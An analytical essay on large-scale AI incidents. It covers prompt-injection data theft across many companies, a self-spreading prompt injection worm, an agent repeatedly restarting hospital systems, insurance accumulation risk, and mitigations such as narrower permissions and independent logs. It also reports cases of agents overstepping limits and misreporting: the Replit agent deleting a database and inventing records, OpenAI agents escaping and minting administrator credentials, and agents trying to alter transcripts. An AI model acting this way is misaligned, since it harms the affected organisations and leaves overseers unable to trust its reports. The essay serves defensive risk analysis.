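Suppose a criminal finds a flaw like EchoLeak and emails 20 employees at each of 5,000 companies. The assistant leaks data whenever an employee's question leads it to retrieve one of these emails.

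If each email has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a leak, about 910 of the 5,000 companies will lose data. If the provider blocks the attack when a tenth of the leaks have happened, the number falls to about 99. The provider is in the best position to notice early, because it can see similar requests from many customers. If it doesn't notice, the first sign of the attack may be a ransom demand.

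Once the provider knows, it can suspend the vulnerable feature within hours, causing an outage, and repair it afterwards. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, though it knew of no attack that it had to stop. The slowest stage comes next, when each company has to work out which text was stolen and which passwords were in it. Cloudflare needed 16 days to notify its customers after the Drift theft, even with logs to work from. If a company misses a stolen password, the thieves may use it to get into another supplier's systems, as they appear to have done at Gainsight.

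Several conditions must hold together for this to happen:

- Many companies use a product with the same flaw.
- The product combines private data, outside text and a way to send data out.
- The attack works despite differences in the companies' settings.
- A criminal finds the flaw and uses it before anyone fixes it.
- The provider misses the first wave of thefts.

Researchers have repeatedly observed the first two. ShadowLeak worked in every test, but that doesn't show it would have worked in thousands of differently configured mailboxes. No published case shows a criminal using such a flaw on a large scale, or a provider failing to notice it.

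### Miessler's prompt injection worm

*I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (2026), by the security writer Daniel Miessler, describes a data theft that spreads by itself. An attacker sends a message to a long list of addresses. Each AI model that reads it sends the victim's data to the attacker and forwards the message to the victim's contacts. Miessler sets out six assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence by December 2026 |
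|---|---|
| Open models match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027 | Roughly on schedule in cybersecurity. At a lag of six to seven months, they would match Fable 5 around the turn of the year and GPT-6 Astra by about April |
| An attacker has spent months or years collecting targets | Plausible, since email addresses are easy to collect, but there is no direct evidence |
| The attacker is waiting for more people to connect agents | No evidence, and hard to disprove, because a waiting attacker does nothing visible |
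| People very probably have AI reading their email and texts | Partly true. OpenAI's agents had 35 million weekly users in September, and not all of them connect a mailbox |
| The attacker's injections work on the leading closed and open models | Researchers have done this to one product at a time |
| The message sends itself to new victims | Agents have copied injections in simulated tools and in Word, but nobody has reported copying between organisations |

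The assumption about open models matters less for starting the attack, since Måløy got Copilot to copy his instructions without using a model as strong as GPT-6 to write them. A strong, unrestricted model would help more once the attack was under way, because it could write new instructions each time a provider blocked the old ones.

Waiting for more targets is also risky for an attacker, because those targets may be harder to hijack. OpenAI cut its models' failure rate on indirect injections about 18-fold between its July and September releases. But the attacker chooses when to start, so the conditions don't have to coincide by chance.

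Miessler also assumes, without saying so, that an assistant that reads email can send messages without approval. It couldn't spread the worm otherwise. Many assistants only write drafts, so employees would stop the worm if they noticed anything odd before pressing send.

The first stage could be very short. In the earlier example, each hijacked agent reaches 60 others and leads to 1.2 new cases. Starting with 100 hijacked agents, the worm sends 6,000 messages in the first round. If one message in 10,000 leads somebody to raise the alarm, the chance that nobody has raised it is 55 percent after one round, 27 percent after two and 11 percent after three. If agents answer every ten minutes, three rounds take half an hour. Even then, an alarm doesn't guarantee a response, as OpenAI's experience in June showed.

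Providers would then have to keep blocking new versions of the worm. Each provider can protect only its own products, so stopping a worm that works on several companies' models would require several companies to act. Some customers would probably switch off their assistants until the blocks worked reliably. Recovery would then involve replacing every exposed password and token and cleaning infected files.

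Miessler expects victims to notice a loud attack within hours, because the thieves publish or upload everything at once. In a quieter version, the thieves choose fewer targets and use the stolen credentials discreetly for months. This trade-off between reach and secrecy is convincing, since each copy a worm sends gives somebody another chance to notice it. The Drift thieves' search for passwords and keys is the nearest precedent for the quiet version, though they didn't need a worm.

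### An agent that disrupts an essential service

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how an agent can turn a small fault into a large one. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that respond to computer faults, gives the example of an agent that tries to fix an unhealthy service by restarting it. If its first decision is wrong, each action based on it can make things worse.

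Suppose a hospital group gives such an agent administrator access to its patient records system. The system slows down, the agent restarts it, and the restart interrupts thousands of requests. Staff resend the requests, which slows the system further, and the agent restarts it again. If the agent acts every 30 seconds and a technician intervenes after 15 minutes, it will have taken 30 actions. Doctors notice the outage at once but may not know the agent is causing it.

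Turning off the agent ends the restarts. If the agent has also deleted records or changed settings, the hospital has to restore them from backups, which will take much longer if the agent could reach the backups too. Meanwhile, emergency departments may have to send patients elsewhere. An outage at one hospital group could therefore meet the working definition. If a provider had sent the same faulty update to 200 hospitals, their systems could all fail on the same day.

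An attacker could cause the same outage deliberately, perhaps by changing the agent's standing instructions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on AI insurance, cites an autonomous agent that took two hours to get into the database of Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. The agent could have rewritten the instructions for Lilli, which had more than 40,000 users. An attacker with that access wouldn't need to deliver a prompt injection to each user.

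A disaster of this kind requires an agent that has authority over a service people depend on, can take harmful actions without approval, and acts faster than staff can respond. The service must also lack a working fallback. Some of these conditions have occurred in ordinary companies. An agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database after its user told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. In a hospital, false records could be more dangerous than missing ones because staff might act on them. None of the cases in the table shows an agent stopping an essential service.

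Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports Wooldridge's two examples, a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI decision that brings down a major company. Both depend on an error not being caught in time to prevent most of the harm. In the car example, most of a fleet must install the update before the first crashes reveal the fault, so releasing it gradually would save lives. In the company example, the AI must make a very large, irreversible decision that nobody checks first. Neither would be a security incident unless somebody had tampered with the system or fed it false information.

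Automated decisions can also do great harm without an outage. Goedecke compares his scenario to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme from 2016 that wrongly pursued large numbers of welfare recipients for debts and led to suicides. He expects governments and large companies to be careful about which models they use for such work. Robodebt is a reason to doubt this, because a government ran it.

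### How large the losses could be

Insurers pricing these possibilities worry most about accumulation risk, in which one event causes losses to many policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays $1 million a year on average, and $5 million is enough in more than 99.9 percent of years. If one shared flaw causes all the claims, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer must pay $1 billion about once in 1,000 years.

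The AI market is concentrated in this way. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 percent of the models that businesses use through APIs, and that three cloud companies provide about 60 percent of the computing services that agents run on.

As of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that didn't mention AI, which is known as silent coverage. Insurers have begun to remove this coverage. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an optional form, available in the United States since January, that excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The form would matter most in the hospital example, where patients might sue over injuries. Data theft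 more often falls under cyber insurance, which has its own terms.

Companies can buy separate AI policies, but these cover at most $50 million and often exclude failures that start with the model's developer. A company may therefore be insured against its own agent's mistake but not against a fault that affects every customer of the same model. Trout and colleagues point out that this exclusion is almost impossible to apply without detailed logs, which are needed to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

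Insurers and customers may also disagree about how many events have occurred. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Suppose a policy pays at most $10 million per event, and one flaw causes 1,000 claims of $50,000 each. The insurer owes $10 million if the claims are one event but up to $50 million if they are separate.

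Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb a catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but would cover almost nothing above $50 billion. If each of the 910 companies in the theft example lost $1 million, the total would be $910 million, well within that range. But even past losses are hard to measure. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions, while Parametrix's figure of $5.4 billion covered only the largest companies.

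The paper's most alarming estimate is that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, because insurers might withdraw cover, companies might stop using AI, and investors might sell. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines and builders had to stop work because they could no longer get the terrorism insurance they needed. But by the paper's figures, those attacks caused about $56 billion in direct losses and $150 billion in total, which is less than three times the direct losses. The AI estimate implies a total at least 20 times the direct damage. AI investment is now a large part of US growth, so a bigger ratio than in 2001 is possible, but the comparison doesn't support one that large.

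The same paper gives several reasons why correlated losses may be limited:

- Each large developer offers several families of models, which fail in different ways.
- Most companies that build applications keep a backup with another developer.
- Developers replace or repair much of the technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to accumulate.
- Researchers have found most of the known vulnerabilities, and no attack on the technology as a whole has caused a major loss.

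Backups help in an outage but not after a theft, and the Word attack still worked after the model was changed. The lack of a large incident so far is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure that affects many systems at once.

Trout and colleagues also estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents doubled while use grew 4.5-fold, so after two years the rate was (2 ÷ 4.5)², or about 20 percent, of its starting value. This is some of the best evidence that the failure rate is falling, though they warn that the data are noisy. The number of incidents still rose fourfold, and the worst ones became more serious.

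Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for AI agents and would benefit if insurers required one. The paper's account of how losses accumulate is more useful than its totals because, as the paper acknowledges, the industry still needs formal disaster scenarios with estimated losses.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic told prospective investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. The company also disclosed that it has promised to compensate others without an upper limit, but such a promise protects a customer only as long as Anthropic can pay.

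### Why operators and regulators have different priorities

The organisations that run AI products have most reason to worry about mistakes by their own agents, followed by outages and the theft of their data. These are the failures they are most likely to pay for, and they can reduce them by changing permissions or adding checks. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of business leaders had slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

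Regulators have more reason than individual companies to put simultaneous failures and the loss of essential services first. Suppose each of 5,000 companies has a 10 percent chance each year of a mistake by an AI agent that costs it $1 million. Suppose there is also a 0.2 percent chance each year of a single theft that costs every one of them $2 million. Each company loses an average of $100,000 a year to mistakes and $4,000 to the shared theft, so its managers sensibly work on mistakes first.

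Mistakes cost the 5,000 companies a total of about $500 million a year, compared with an average of $20 million a year for the theft. But the mistakes affect about 500 companies at different times, while the theft costs $10 billion at once. Investigators, insurers and emergency services that can handle failures one after another may not be able to handle thousands at the same time. A regulator can therefore reasonably give priority to the theft, even though its average cost is much lower.

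The two groups also differ over harm to outsiders. When a hospital's agent fails, patients suffer much of the harm, and when OpenAI's agents escaped, Hugging Face had to respond. A worm could matter even more to regulators, because each company would see only its own infected messages and might underestimate the outbreak.

Near misses are the hardest to agree on, because a company that reports one risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes suppress investigators' findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and make it easier to report lesser ones voluntarily.

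### Measures that would shorten an incident

**Narrower permissions** limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: read untrusted material, see private data, and either communicate externally or make important changes. The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta from theft to sabotage. It would stop an assistant from stealing mail in response to an outsider's message, but it wouldn't stop the hospital agent, which can cause an outage without reading anything an outsider wrote. That agent needs a limit on its actions, such as requiring a person's approval after three restarts.

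**Revocable credentials** let a company end an intruder's access without shutting down the whole service. Larsen and colleagues also recommend limiting how long a login session lasts, so that stolen access expires even if nobody notices the theft. If the intruder has a signing key that can create new credentials, defenders also have to replace that key. On 19 July, some of OpenAI's agents found such a key, which earlier agents had left in a readable part of a shared service, and used it to create new administrator credentials.

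**Independent logs** help investigators find out what happened sooner, as the surviving logs did for Cloudflare after the Drift theft. An agent's own transcript is less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the OpenAI agents they examined showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, apparently to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people, so the logs should be on a system that the agent can't change. Investigators may also need to interview staff and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

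**Staged release** works only if each stage lasts long enough for people to notice a fault. In 2025 OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users objected. A release that reaches every customer in two days gives almost no protection against a fault that takes a week to notice. Urgent security fixes can't always wait that long, so their developers need faster tests and an easy way to restore the previous version. Staged release does little against a worm, because a worm exploits a weakness that customers already have.

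**A tested way to switch the system off** matters in all three scenarios, because delay allows more thefts, copies or harmful repairs. OpenAI began stopping its tests within hours of the alert on 19 July, but it didn't stop all training and use of the main research model until 25 July. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. To switch off every copy, a company needs an up-to-date list of its running agents and a shutdown control that the agents can't reach.

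Switching off an agent also has to be safer than leaving it on. A hospital that regularly practises working without its agents can stop them at the first sign of trouble.
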